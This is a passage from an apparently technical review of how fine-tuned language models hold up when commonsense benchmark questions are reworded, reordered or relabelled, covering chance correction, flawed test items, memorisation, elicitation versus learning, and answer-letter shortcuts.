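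Another approach compares models that start from the same score. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested more than 350 models on SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia, and 15 other reading datasets. They fitted a trend to the fully fine-tuned models and measured how far other models lay above it, a distance called effective robustness. Zero-shot and few-shot models lay well above the trend. The best fine-tuned model beat the best few-shot model by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but they did about equally well on the other datasets.

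Almost none of that lead survived, although the comparison involves two different models and tests reading comprehension, not common sense. Effective robustness also differs from gain retention, because it shows which kind of model does better on other datasets at a given SQuAD score, whereas gain retention estimates how much a particular model still benefits from fine-tuning.

### Chance and the room to fall

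A model at 85% has more to lose than a model at 55%, especially on a test with two options, where guessing gets 50%. The usual correction, given in *MuseBench* (2026), rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. For a test with K options,

adjusted accuracy = (A − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

*STEER-ME* (2025) uses an older rule from test theory, which gives one point for a right answer and subtracts 1/(K − 1) for a wrong one. The two rules give the same result when averaged over all questions.

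Applied to the invented example, the correction can reverse the verdict:

| Test | Untuned, adjusted | Share lost | Fine-tuned, adjusted | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 10% to 0% | 100% | 70% to 30% | 57% |
| Five options | 44% to 38% | 14% | 81% to 56% | 31% |

On a two-option test, the untuned model's five-point drop erases its entire margin above chance. A small drop from a score near chance is therefore not evidence of robustness. On a five-option test, where chance is lower, the same scores still make the fine-tuned model look more brittle.

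Gain retention is 50% in both rows. As long as the perturbation doesn't change the number of options, the correction cancels out, because it subtracts the same chance level from both models' scores and divides both by the same number. Other scales do change the result. Awadalla and colleagues plot scores as log odds, log[A / (1 − A)], which stretch differences near 100%. On that scale, retention in the example is 40%.

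Flip rates need a correction too, because the agreement expected from guessing depends on the format of the test (*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, 2026). Two random answers agree half the time with two options and a fifth of the time with five, so a guesser would have a flip rate of 50% on PIQA and 80% on CommonsenseQA. The expected flip rate also rises with the number of versions of each question. With four options and four rotations, as in Hanna and Feng's experiment, a guesser would flip on about 98% of questions, so Llama's 54.7% is poor but far from random.

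### From a drop to "no reasoning"

Some researchers draw a much larger conclusion from low scores on perturbed items. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) perturbs mathematics problems in Bangla. No model scored above 34% on one type of perturbation, and the paper concludes that current models "fundamentally lack" complex, multi-step logical reasoning.

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general form of this argument. A model that has a capacity should do well on every task for which that capacity is enough. If it fails at one such task, we should be less confident that it has the capacity, because the capacity no longer best explains its successes elsewhere. The paper compares this to a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor would reasonably suspect cheating or memorised answers.

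This reasoning is sound, but it shows only that confidence should fall. How far depends on whether something other than a missing capacity explains the drop equally well.

**The perturbed item may no longer have a valid answer.** Suppose a perturbation makes half the questions on a two-option test unanswerable, so that any model can only guess at them. Accuracy would fall from 55% to 52.5% for the untuned model and from 85% to 67.5% for the fine-tuned one, and gain retention would be 50%. These figures are very close to those in the example above, but they give no evidence about whether the fine-tuned model relies on shortcuts. Someone therefore has to check that the altered items can still be answered. Romanou and colleagues had a language model judge 100 items for each combination of benchmark and perturbation, and three experts labelled further samples for the riskiest changes, such as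 typos and deleted words. They found that 99.8% of the judged items kept all the information needed to answer.

Their results probably don't come from broken questions. Typos and similar changes to words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3 across six multiple-choice benchmarks, counting only the most damaging change on each. Neither model is new, and the six benchmarks include none of the five commonsense tests described earlier.

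A perturbed item can be harder than the original even if it still has a valid answer. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a dispute over letter puzzles in which a model has to continue a pattern such as ABC becoming ABE. Lewis and Mitchell scrambled the order of the alphabet, saw accuracy fall and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version also requires counting positions in a list, which language models do badly. The drop in accuracy could therefore reflect a failure of either analogy or counting.

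Perturbations can also make questions easier. Romanou and colleagues found that rewording questions with GPT-4o did little harm to scores and occasionally improved them, and they suggest the rewording may have standardised the language. So a small drop on machine-written paraphrases is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems.

The scoring program may have missed the answer. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared rigid rules for extracting answers with a language model acting as judge. Accuracy varied much more between prompts under the rigid rules, and it was lower on average because the rules missed valid answers. The study concludes that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts is an artefact of scoring. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, since Hanna and Feng found high flip rates even though most answers in their direct tests were readable.

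Errors in extracting answers are a particular risk for fine-tuned models. A model trained on thousands of questions with options A to E may still answer "B" when the options are labelled 1 to 5. If the extraction program accepts only digits, it will count a correct choice as wrong. Hanna and Feng guard against this by reporting accuracy twice, once with unreadable answers counted as errors and once without them.

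People's scores may also drop when inputs are perturbed, and if they do, a model's drop can't show that it lacks something people have. Grzankowski and colleagues mention the Moses illusion, in which many people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. They know the story, but the familiar question prompts a familiar answer, and we don't conclude from the mistake that people can't reason. Some language models made the same mistake.

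A fair comparison with people also requires their scores on the perturbed questions, not just the original ones, under conditions comparable to the models'. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment on nested sentences in which people did better than language models. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models were tested zero-shot. When Lampinen gave the models a few examples, they did as well as the people or better.

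Even if a study rules out all four explanations, it can rarely conclude that the model does no reasoning. A fine-tuned model that falls from 85% to 65% on a two-option test is still well above chance. It might rely on a shortcut for some questions and on relevant knowledge for others. The drop is an estimate of how much of the score depended on whatever the perturbation changed.

### Flawed questions and memorised answers

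All these measures assume that the original score is a meaningful baseline, which is doubtful for HellaSwag. In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check all 10,042 questions in the validation set, which most researchers use as the test set. The model marked about 40% of the descriptions as ungrammatical and found nonsense among the wrong endings of 84.5% of questions. It labeled 21.1% of questions as having more than one equally good answer and 3.7% as having the wrong answer marked as correct.

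The figure for multiple answers is probably too high. If people picked at random between two equally good endings on a fifth of the questions, they couldn't score much above 90%, yet Zellers and colleagues reported human accuracy of 95.6%. But even a smaller number of such questions would distort perturbation results, because a model that switches between two good endings counts as unstable and loses a point even though both choices are reasonable.

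Chizhov and colleagues then removed the description from each question, or replaced it with meaningless filler text. On average, 68% of the models' predictions stayed the same without the description, and all ten models they compared got the same 18% or so of questions right without it. They ran similar checks on other tests with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. The last column below shows the agreement rates corrected for chance.

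| Test | Accuracy | Accuracy without the question | Same answer both times | Agreement above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.2% | 64.6% | 58.8% | 45% |
| PIQA | 86.4% | 77.1% | 81.3% | 63% |
| WinoGrande | 58.9% | 49.8% | 49.6% | about 0 |

The choice of perturbation matters because a model that picks the same PIQA solution with or without the goal will rarely change its answer when the goal is reworded. Its accuracy will hold up and its gain retention may be high, but only because its answers depend little on the part that changed. WinoGrande doesn't have this problem, since accuracy without the question is no better than guessing.

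Chizhov and colleagues conclude that HellaSwag is a weak measure of common sense, but accept that it carries some useful signal because the intended answer is the most plausible in the great majority of questions.

A model may also have seen the test questions and their answers during training. This would inflate its original score, and a perturbation that stopped it from recognising the questions would bring the score down to its true level. The drop would look like brittle reasoning, but the cause would be memorisation. Memorisation can distort gain retention in either direction. Suppose memorised answers lift an untuned model from 55% to 65%, while the fine-tuned model scores 85%. If the perturbation takes the untuned model back to 55% and the fine-tuned one to 80%, the gain grows from 20 to 25 points and retention is 125%.

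Chizhov and colleagues doubt that memorisation explains their HellaSwag results. Many of the predictions that stayed the same when the description was removed were wrong, and a model that had memorised the answers should have got those questions right. They also found no sign that Llama 3.2 1B was more consistent on questions that closely resembled items in the HellaSwag training set. They can't rule out memorisation in models whose training data is undisclosed.

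Writing new questions is the standard defence against memorisation, but Grzankowski and colleagues point out that it is unclear how new a question has to be. If only the names in a familiar story change, a memorised answer may still be correct, and a model can pass the perturbed test for the same reason it passed the original.

### Consistency and competence

These disputes stem from a disagreement about what it means to understand something. On one view, understanding includes consistency. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) argues that a model that truly understands concepts and how to manipulate them should cope with surface changes. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, likewise treat success that collapses under small variations as a type of reasoning failure. People usually judge each other this way. Someone who knows that a trophy is too large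 for a suitcase, but loses track when the sentence changes tense, doesn't seem to have grasped the situation.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the requirement should be stricter for models than for people. A short exam works for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and a good exam is designed to catch those. If models misunderstand in other ways, they can pass the same exam without understanding. In tests of 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, seven models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time but often failed to apply the concepts they had just defined. The reported failure rate for recognising examples was 55% on a scale where 100% means guessing, so the models got a little over a quarter of these yes-or-no questions wrong.

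Consistent right answers don't prove that a model relies on a single underlying representation. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024), which compared a model's answers across languages, notes that the model could have learned each right answer separately in each language, and argues that making the same mistake in two languages is better evidence of a single representation.

The opposing view starts from the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, which is what a person or system knows, and performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) illustrates the distinction with babies. In experiments, they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, so they seem to know that things fall. They still drop their toys, which can look like ignorance of falling, because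 they have poor control of their hands.

Language models face their own obstacles, such as the required answer format, which hid part of what the smallest Qwen3 model could do on PIQA. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests measuring a model's competence by the probabilities it assigns to text and its performance by its replies to prompts. Too little computation can also be an obstacle. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. In one WinoGrande sentence, someone making lamps needed larger jars because the ____ were too big. The model preferred "jars" for the blank after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more.

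This view could excuse any failure unless researchers test whether the ability appears once the supposed obstacle is removed. Firestone's other example describes such a test. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that might be because of their vocal tracts, so researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim to sign. He picked up some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Since removing the obstacle had not revealed a hidden ability, it was more reasonable to conclude that there wasn't one.

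Perturbation studies can apply the same test. If researchers suspect that an unfamiliar answer format caused a drop, they can score the perturbed items by the likelihood of each option instead. If they suspect that the model had too little computation, they can let it reason before it answers. They have to make the same change for both the untuned and the fine-tuned model, on the original and the perturbed items, or the change itself will alter the gain they are trying to measure.

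## What fine-tuning teaches: task format, knowledge or repeated answers

Whether a gain survives perturbation depends on what the model learned from the training questions. It may have learned mainly the task format, including what the questions look like, what counts as an answer, and that it should compare the options. Its knowledge would then come from pretraining, and fine-tuning would only make that knowledge usable, which researchers call elicitation. The model may instead have learned new facts, or it may have learned which answers and cues recur in the dataset, such as the vegetables that are often the right answers to questions about vegetables.

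| What the model learned | Expected during training | Expected after rewording | Expected after an edit that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The format | A few examples on almost any subject give most of the gain | The gain survives | The gain survives |
| New facts | The gain grows with the number of relevant facts | The gain survives if the model can use the facts in other words | The gain survives if the same facts settle the new question |
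| Repeated answers and cues | The gain is largest on questions that resemble training questions | The gain survives if the cue is still there | The gain disappears, because the cue still points to the old answer |

Rewording is therefore a poor way to tell task format, knowledge and repeated answers apart. Facts and cues can also be hard to separate. One WinoGrande training item involves a steel property and a wooden one, and the model must work out which was harder. A model that connects "steel" with "harder" learns both a fact about steel and a word association that will sometimes mislead it.

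### Winograd sentences before and after training

Elazar and colleagues tried to separate what models learn in pretraining from what they learn in fine-tuning. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, three families of models pretrained to fill in hidden words. They replaced the pronoun with the correct noun and hid the word that differs between the two sentences of the pair. One sentence ends "because the trophy is too ___" and the other "because the brown suitcase is too ___", and the model chooses between "large" and "small" each time. They avoided the more obvious test, hiding the pronoun and comparing the probabilities of "trophy" and "suitcase", because a model may split "suitcase" into two tokens, and the number of blanks would then hint at the answer.

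They also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on WinoGrande in the usual way, training it to choose between the two nouns, and tested it on full sentences and two kinds of fragment. One kind leaves out both nouns ("doesn't fit into because it is too large"), and the other keeps only the part with the pronoun. The pair scores below are group scores, so a pair counts only if the model answers correctly for both sentences.

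| RoBERTa-large | WinoGrande, single | WinoGrande, pairs | Original schemas, single | Original schemas, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Untuned, hidden-word test | 54.9% | 12.5% | 73.9% | 47.8% |
| Fine-tuned, full sentences | 71.5% | 58.5% | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| Fine-tuned, nouns removed | 53.1% | 31.1% | 60.7% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuned, pronoun part only | 53.1% | 22.3% | 64.9% | 33.9% |

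With only the fragments, the fine-tuned model scored at most six points above chance on WinoGrande pairs, so cues within the fragments can explain only a small part of its 58.5%. Cues that link a noun to another word in the sentence could explain more, because removing the nouns also removes those cues.

The fragments revealed more about the answers on the original schemas, but fine-tuning wasn't necessarily the reason. The model solved the trophy pair from fragments alone, and Elazar and colleagues found the trophy sentence on three websites, two of which were in an index of the web crawl that reportedly supplied part of RoBERTa's pretraining text.

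The study also varied the number of training examples. This table shows pair scores on held-out WinoGrande questions.

| Training examples | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 16.6% | 17.2% |
| 1,000 | 15.3% | 16.3% | 42.9% |
| 2,000 | 22.3% | 16.4% | 53.3% |
| 4,000 | 21.7% | 18.9% | 55.7% |
| 10,000 | 31.9% | 52.3% | 60.0% |
| 16,000 | 39.3% | 53.1% | 64.2% |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that the models gained no commonsense reasoning ability from pretraining, and that much of the ability the models later showed came from fine-tuning. The researchers also consider fine-tuning a hopeless way to teach common sense, because there are far too many everyday facts to fit in a training set. A model might learn from one item that steel is hard, but it won't learn anything about styrofoam from that item.

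ALBERT's curve doesn't fit this account well. It made about three quarters of its total gain with the first 2,000 examples, which is too few to cover much of everyday life. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that ALBERT may already have had some of the knowledge and learned from the examples how to reason with it.

RoBERTa's flat start probably arose in part because the usual method adds an untrained classification head, and some of the early training data went into making it work. When the researchers kept the model's original word-prediction layer instead, RoBERTa solved 35.6% of pairs after 1,000 examples, compared with 16.3% with the new head. After 16,000 examples, however, it solved 41.7% with the original layer, which was worse than with the new head.

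### Guessing and preferring one word

All six untuned models solved less than 21% of WinoGrande pairs, which is below chance, though Elazar and colleagues describe this performance as random.

The single and pair scores together show how often a model repeated its answer. The two sentences in a pair have different right answers, so a model that gets exactly one right must have given the same answer to both.

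| RoBERTa-large on WinoGrande pairs | Both right | Same answer twice | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Untuned | 12.5% | 84.7% | 2.8% |
| Fine-tuned | 58.5% | 26.1% | 15.5% |

Untuned RoBERTa chose the same word for both sentences in 85% of pairs, which is a systematic preference for one word. It changed its answer in the other 15% and was correct in about 82% of those. After fine-tuning, it changed its answer in 74% of pairs and was correct in 79% of those.

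Most of the improvement therefore came from changing the answer more often. This suggests that the untuned model had some relevant knowledge, but a strong preference for one word kept that knowledge out of its answers. The evidence is limited because the untuned model changed its answer in fewer than 30 pairs, probably those where the sentence gave the clearest signal. A better zero-shot test would check which of the two sentences makes "large" more probable, because a general preference for "large" would then cancel out.

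The two conditions also posed different tasks, since the untuned model chose an adjective and the fine-tuned model chose a noun. To check whether this mattered, Elazar and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on each task. It solved 55.9% of pairs when choosing the noun and 65.0% when choosing the adjective. They infer that choosing the adjective is easier, so the untuned scores are if anything too high. But this check shows only which task is easier after training, which can remove a preference for "large" that an untuned model would keep.

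Their conclusion also rests heavily on WinoGrande. Without fine-tuning, RoBERTa-large solved nearly half of the original Winograd pairs and the largest ALBERT solved 57.6%. Excluding the schemas that earlier researchers had identified as solvable by word association lowered these scores only to 42.5% and 54.8%. Elazar and colleagues trust these results less because the original schemas contain more shortcuts and the models may have memorised some of them. Those are fair concerns, but some WinoGrande sentences, such as those about steel properties, are unnatural, as Elazar and colleagues also note. Part of the gain from fine-tuning may just come from familiarity with such sentences.

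### Prefix-tuning and Autoprompt

One way to separate elicitation from learning is to limit how much training can change the model. In *Exploring Strategies for Generalizable Commonsense Reasoning with Pre-trained Models*, Ma, Ilievski and colleagues (2021) compared three methods on the pretrained models GPT-2 and BART.

Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's weights, of which BART has 400 million. Prefix-tuning freezes those weights and trains a small set of additional numbers, called prefix states (1.44 million for BART), which feed into the model's attention mechanism at every layer. Attention combines information from different parts of the text, so the prefix states act like extra context placed before the question. Autoprompt changes no weights at all, so the model's knowledge still comes entirely from pretraining. It adds ten tokens to the question and repeatedly swaps them for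 others that make the training answers more probable. The resulting prompt may mean nothing to a person.

The main test was ProtoQA, a set of questions such as what a monk probably wouldn't own. The model gives a ranked list of answers, and the score depends on how many people gave the same ones. The better of the two models scored 20.9% on its top answer without training, 28.2% with Autoprompt, 45.5% with prefix-tuning and 53.6% with full fine-tuning. With ten answers allowed, prefix-tuning and full fine-tuning both scored about 63%.

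Ma and colleagues then trained the models on two subsets of the data. The non-overlap split contained 18,855 question-answer pairs whose answers shared no words with the test answers. The similarity split contained 17,461 pairs whose questions were the closest matches to the test questions. If fine-tuning taught only the format, both splits should have worked about equally well.

Full fine-tuning did as well on the similarity split as on all 44,964 pairs, but its score fell drastically on the non-overlap split. Prefix-tuning's score fell less. Autoprompt scored about the same on every split and scored highest of the three on the non-overlap split. Ma and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning learns content as well as format, while Autoprompt learns only the format.

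The two splits are nearly the same size, so the contrast between them is good evidence that content matters. But a model trained on the non-overlap split sees nearly 19,000 pairs without a single word from the test answers, and it may learn that such words are unlikely to be right. Full fine-tuning can suppress those words much more strongly than ten added tokens can, so some of the drop may come from this suppression rather than from the lack of useful answers in training.

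In the second test, CommonGen, the model gets three to five concepts and has to write a sentence that uses them all. The control was a random training subset of the same size as the low-overlap one. On CIDEr, a score for similarity to human-written sentences, full fine-tuning got 17.1 with the random subset and 15.9 with the low-overlap one. Prefix-tuning got 17.2 and 16.6. Reducing the overlap had a small effect, perhaps because the input already supplies most of the content words. Autoprompt scored only about 1 on every split and produced no meaningful sentences. Since the method itself sometimes fails, its low scores can't show that a model lacks knowledge.

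### Thirty rewritten questions

Ma and colleagues also made small changes to 30 ProtoQA questions so that different answers became correct. For example, they changed a question about vegetables as big as your head to one about vegetables as big as your fist. BART, trained with each of the three methods, gave ten answers to every question, and four researchers judged the answers.

| Method | Original questions | Rewritten questions | Drop | Answers repeated |
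|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 54.8% | 42.3% | 12.5 points | 44.7% |
| Prefix-tuning | 53.6% | 42.3% | 11.3 points | 44.7% |
| Autoprompt | 43.7% | 30.9% | 12.8 points | 38.1% |

The two lighter methods lost less performance than full fine-tuning on the adversarial training split, but about as much on the rewritten questions. A method can evidently be more robust to missing training data without being better at handling changes in the question.

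Most of the repeated answers probably come from pretraining, which makes broccoli and cabbage likely answers to almost any request for a vegetable. Ma and colleagues instead take the repetition as a sign that the models retrieve memorised training answers without reasoning. The Autoprompt result makes this doubtful, because ten tokens can't store many training answers, yet that model still repeated 38.1% of its answers.

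Autoprompt can also serve as a rough stand-in for an untuned model that can handle the task format. Full fine-tuning beat it by 11.1 points on the original questions and 11.4 on the rewritten ones, so rewriting the questions did not reduce its advantage. In the monk example, the fine-tuned model changed its list from cars and money to crosses, books and a rosary when the question asked what a monk would own. The Autoprompt model listed money first both times. But the fine-tuned model named hockey first both for a sport that needs a lot of equipment and for one that doesn't.

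Thirty questions are too few for a firm conclusion. Ma and colleagues also picked original questions that the models had answered at least partly correctly, which favours the original scores, and they thought the new questions were harder. Both factors could have caused a drop in scores under all three methods.

### Teaching facts

Another approach is to teach a model everyday facts without showing it the test's training questions. In *A Study of Zero-shot Adaptation with Commonsense Knowledge*, Zhang, Ilievski and colleagues (2022) turned statements from databases such as ConceptNet into multiple-choice questions and trained models on them. The table gives their results for RoBERTa-large.

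| Test | Untuned | Trained on artificial questions | Trained on the test's own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 45.0% | 66.4% | 78.5% |
| Social IQA | 47.3% | 63.6% | 76.6% |
| PIQA | 67.6% | 72.6% | 79.2% |
| WinoGrande | 57.5% | 60.0% | 79.3% |

The artificial questions gave the model more than half of the full gain on CommonsenseQA and Social IQA, but only about a tenth of it on WinoGrande. CommonsenseQA and Social IQA started from two of the same databases as the artificial questions, so relevant content seems to matter. But RoBERTa-large did best with only 5% of the artificial questions. If it had mainly been learning facts, more questions should have helped, so it may have learned how to compare options about these kinds of subjects. The larger T5 model did benefit from more data, up to about a third of the set.

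Studies of factual recall in newer models also suggest that fine-tuning is an inefficient way to add knowledge. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, fine-tuned Llama models on questions about places. Accuracy on new questions peaked at 240 training examples and was up to 14 points lower with 1,920. Accuracy stayed below 4% on facts that the models had never recalled before training, but the training data didn't contain those facts, so this result doesn't show that fine-tuning can't teach them. Training on unfamiliar facts also made the models worse at recalling facts they already knew.

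*From Style to Facts* (2025) tested whether models could use facts from their fine-tuning data. A close match between the training and test formats was a good predictor of success, and training on question-and-answer pairs usually worked much better than training on encyclopedia-style articles. Models still had difficulty reasoning with the new facts. They might therefore answer correctly after small changes in wording but fail when a question requires them to combine those facts with other information.

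### Elicitation in larger models

Many researchers now believe that later training mostly brings out abilities acquired in pretraining, an idea known as the superficial alignment hypothesis. Critics reply that on many tasks performance keeps improving for a long time as training continues. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute persists because nobody had defined the claim precisely. They propose

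C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on task T, given the model weights θ

The program can contain training examples, new weights or a prompt. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once the pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the exact minimum length, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit. With models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the mathematics, translation and instruction-following tasks tested. That is smaller than the rank-16 LoRA update for one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which takes about 262 kilobytes at two bytes per number.

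A file of 151 kilobytes could still hold thousands of short facts. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* gives stronger evidence against the idea that the gain is mainly new facts. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, too few to hold many facts, recovered up to half of the gap between the pretrained and the fully fine-tuned model. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. *Bits That Count* likewise finds that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one, and that a single example is sometimes enough.

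None of this rules out shortcuts, which can also be simple. For example, the rule "choose the ending that sounds least like a machine wrote it" would raise a HellaSwag score and takes very little information to encode. A small update shows that the model learned something simple, but that could be the answer format or a shortcut like this one.

Elicitation also depends on what the model can already do. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, training on 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason in writing, recovered much of the reasoning performance in a 32-billion-parameter model. Versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved little or got worse. The models in the 2021 experiments had fewer than a billion parameters, so their slow learning may not generalize to larger ones.

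### How much of a modern gain is format

Answer format can account for a large share of a reported gain, even outside the task a model trained on. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) studied 7-billion-parameter models that trained on mathematics problems and then also scored higher on general multiple-choice tests, including ARC-Challenge. The average gain was 22.5 points with the usual scoring programs. It was only 4.0 points when the same outputs were scored with a program that treated the models alike before and after training and accepted any clearly stated answer. The other 82% of the gain came from writing the answer inside a box, where the usual programs looked for it. When other language models read the responses independently, the estimate was 77%. In one pair of 32-billion-parameter models, however, format explained almost none of the gain.

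The same thing can happen on commonsense tests. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Here, Move Less Elsewhere*, trained a model to write code and then tested it on CommonsenseQA. When the model had to write out its answer, accuracy rose from 65.1% to 74.7% because fewer answers were invalid. When the evaluation program instead compared the likelihoods of the options, accuracy barely changed, from 85.5% to 85.2%. Format effects can also hide a gain. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) first found that fine-tuning had lowered commonsense accuracy by 3.0 points, but when the models answered the same questions with just a letter, it found a gain of 1.7 points.

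A model can be unfamiliar with more of a task than where to put the answer. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, gave base models and their fine-tuned versions the same practice on mathematics tests, using one labelled example and then the models' own majority answers. The average gap between the base and fine-tuned models, 27 points, almost disappeared. But models that had trained on the outputs of a stronger model kept an advantage, so some training adds more than familiarity.

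Other results also suggest that fine-tuning teaches more than format. In *WildSci* (2026), a model trained on science questions learned the multiple-choice format very early, yet its accuracy kept rising. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) used prompts with 25 solved examples, which already showed the untuned Mistral-7B the format clearly. Fine-tuning on 6,615 correct answers to school science questions still raised its accuracy from 60% to 66%. The gain is modest, though training on correct answers alone isn't the most effective method.

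Besides facts and answer formats, a model can learn how to solve one benchmark's type of problem. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on half of MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories, using worked solutions from Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, so memorised answers can't explain the gain. Accuracy didn't rise on a related detective test, and the researchers call this pattern shallow generalisation. But the detective test is a weak control, because the model scored close to chance on it.

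Fine-tuning can also produce both memorisation and real improvement. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes models that had memorised much of their training data and still did well on new questions. They tended to reproduce solution paths from training and assign low probability to other valid ones, a tendency that ordinary accuracy doesn't measure.

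### The 2021 conclusions today

Pretraining does give larger models some common sense. Gopher got just over 70% on WinoGrande without task training, close to the 71.5% that fine-tuned RoBERTa-large got on the paired sentences. The test sets differ slightly, but Gopher was clearly not guessing. Fine-tuning on WinoGrande also helped the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 about twice as much as it helped the smallest version. Both were trained on the same questions, so the difference must come from the models themselves. The larger one may have had more knowledge to draw on or been better at finding cues.

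Elazar and colleagues were probably right that a training set can't supply common sense in general. In the later studies, fine-tuning added facts slowly and brought out existing abilities quickly. The learning curves Elazar and colleagues reported therefore look more like small models learning to use the little common sense they had than like models acquiring it from scratch.

Ma and colleagues' finding that full fine-tuning depends on recurring content is harder to apply to an 8-billion-parameter model. Such a model can probably answer many more of the questions before fine-tuning, so it relies less on the training set for the answers. But it can also memorise the training set more easily.

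Even where elicitation best explains the gain, the knowledge may become available only in the format used for training. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) rewrote multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. Fine-tuning on multiple choice alone mainly raised multiple-choice accuracy and did little to make answers consistent across formats. Qwen3-8B likewise lost most of its WinoGrande gain when Sood and Savelka scored it by the likelihood of the answer text instead of by answer letter.

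## Reordering and relabelling the answer options

Researchers often fine-tune a model to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter. The letter only labels an option, so reordering or relabelling the options doesn't change the question. A model that bases its answer on the content of the options should still find the right one under its new letter. Whether a fine-tuned model does this depends largely on which letters were correct in its training data.

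### Learning letters instead of answers

In letter training, the loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct letter. The model can lower the loss by working out the answer and finding its letter, but anything else that makes the correct letter more probable also works. If "b" is correct more often than the other letters, the model can favour "b". If every question also lists the same options in the same order, the model can memorise what each letter stands for and ignore the list.

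Suppose a test has ten options in a fixed order, and "b" is correct for 60% of the questions. The table compares three invented models.

| What the model does | Original order | Options shuffled | Options shuffled, but letters read by the original list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "b" | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Has memorised what each letter means | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Reads the options | 80% | 80% | 10% |

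After shuffling, the right answer is equally likely to have any of the ten letters, so a model that ignores the list scores 10%. The model that memorised the letters' original meanings still identifies the right category 80% of the time, but it answers with the letter that category had before the shuffle. Looking up its answers in the original list restores its score.

The same lookup gives 60% for the model that always answers "b", so researchers would also have to check the questions whose original answer was another letter. The memorising model can get many of those right, while the model that always answers "b" gets none.

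### CORECODE

In *CORECODE*, Shi, You and colleagues (2023) asked whether the commonsense ability that models gain from fine-tuning is robust. They selected 19,700 Chinese conversations between two people, to which trained annotators added 76,787 pieces of everyday knowledge. Each annotation uses one of 37 relations, called slots, which are grouped into nine domains such as time, cause and consequence. For example, in one conversation a speaker in the army plans to have lunch in the canteen, and the annotation records that the army "spatially contains" the canteen.

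The dataset supports six tasks. In three of them, the model picks an answer from a list. It fills a gap in a conversation with one of three phrases, names the domain of a relation, or names its slot. In the other three, it writes out a piece of everyday knowledge, finds a phrase that clashes with common sense, or infers the causes and consequences of events.

Shi and colleagues first tested models without task training: BLOOM-7.1B, an open multilingual model that had only been pretrained; ChatGLM-6B, an instruction-tuned Chinese model; and ChatGPT, which was then GPT-3.5.

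| Model | Filling a gap | Naming the domain | Naming the slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% | about 28% | 6.7% |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 32.9% | 10.8% | 3.9% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 78.8% | 24.6% | 11.3% |
| ChatGPT | 89.6% | 27.5% | 8.4% |

The chance level for domains assumes that questions about objects list the three object domains and questions about events list the five event domains. Nearly all slot questions have 15 options.

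The researchers then fine-tuned BLOOM and ChatGLM with LoRA on 2,000 to 10,000 examples and tested them on 2,000 others. Both models improved substantially on the three selection tasks, and more training data usually helped.

One perturbation of the test questions replaced the labels a, b and c with 1, 2 and 3, another shuffled the options, and a third did both. Both models became less accurate. Relabelling generally lowered accuracy more than shuffling, and doing both lowered it most. BLOOM's accuracy fell far more than ChatGLM's. On slot identification with shuffled options, the five BLOOM models, trained on increasing amounts of data, scored 7.2%, 7.3%, 7.4%, 7.5% and 7.7%.

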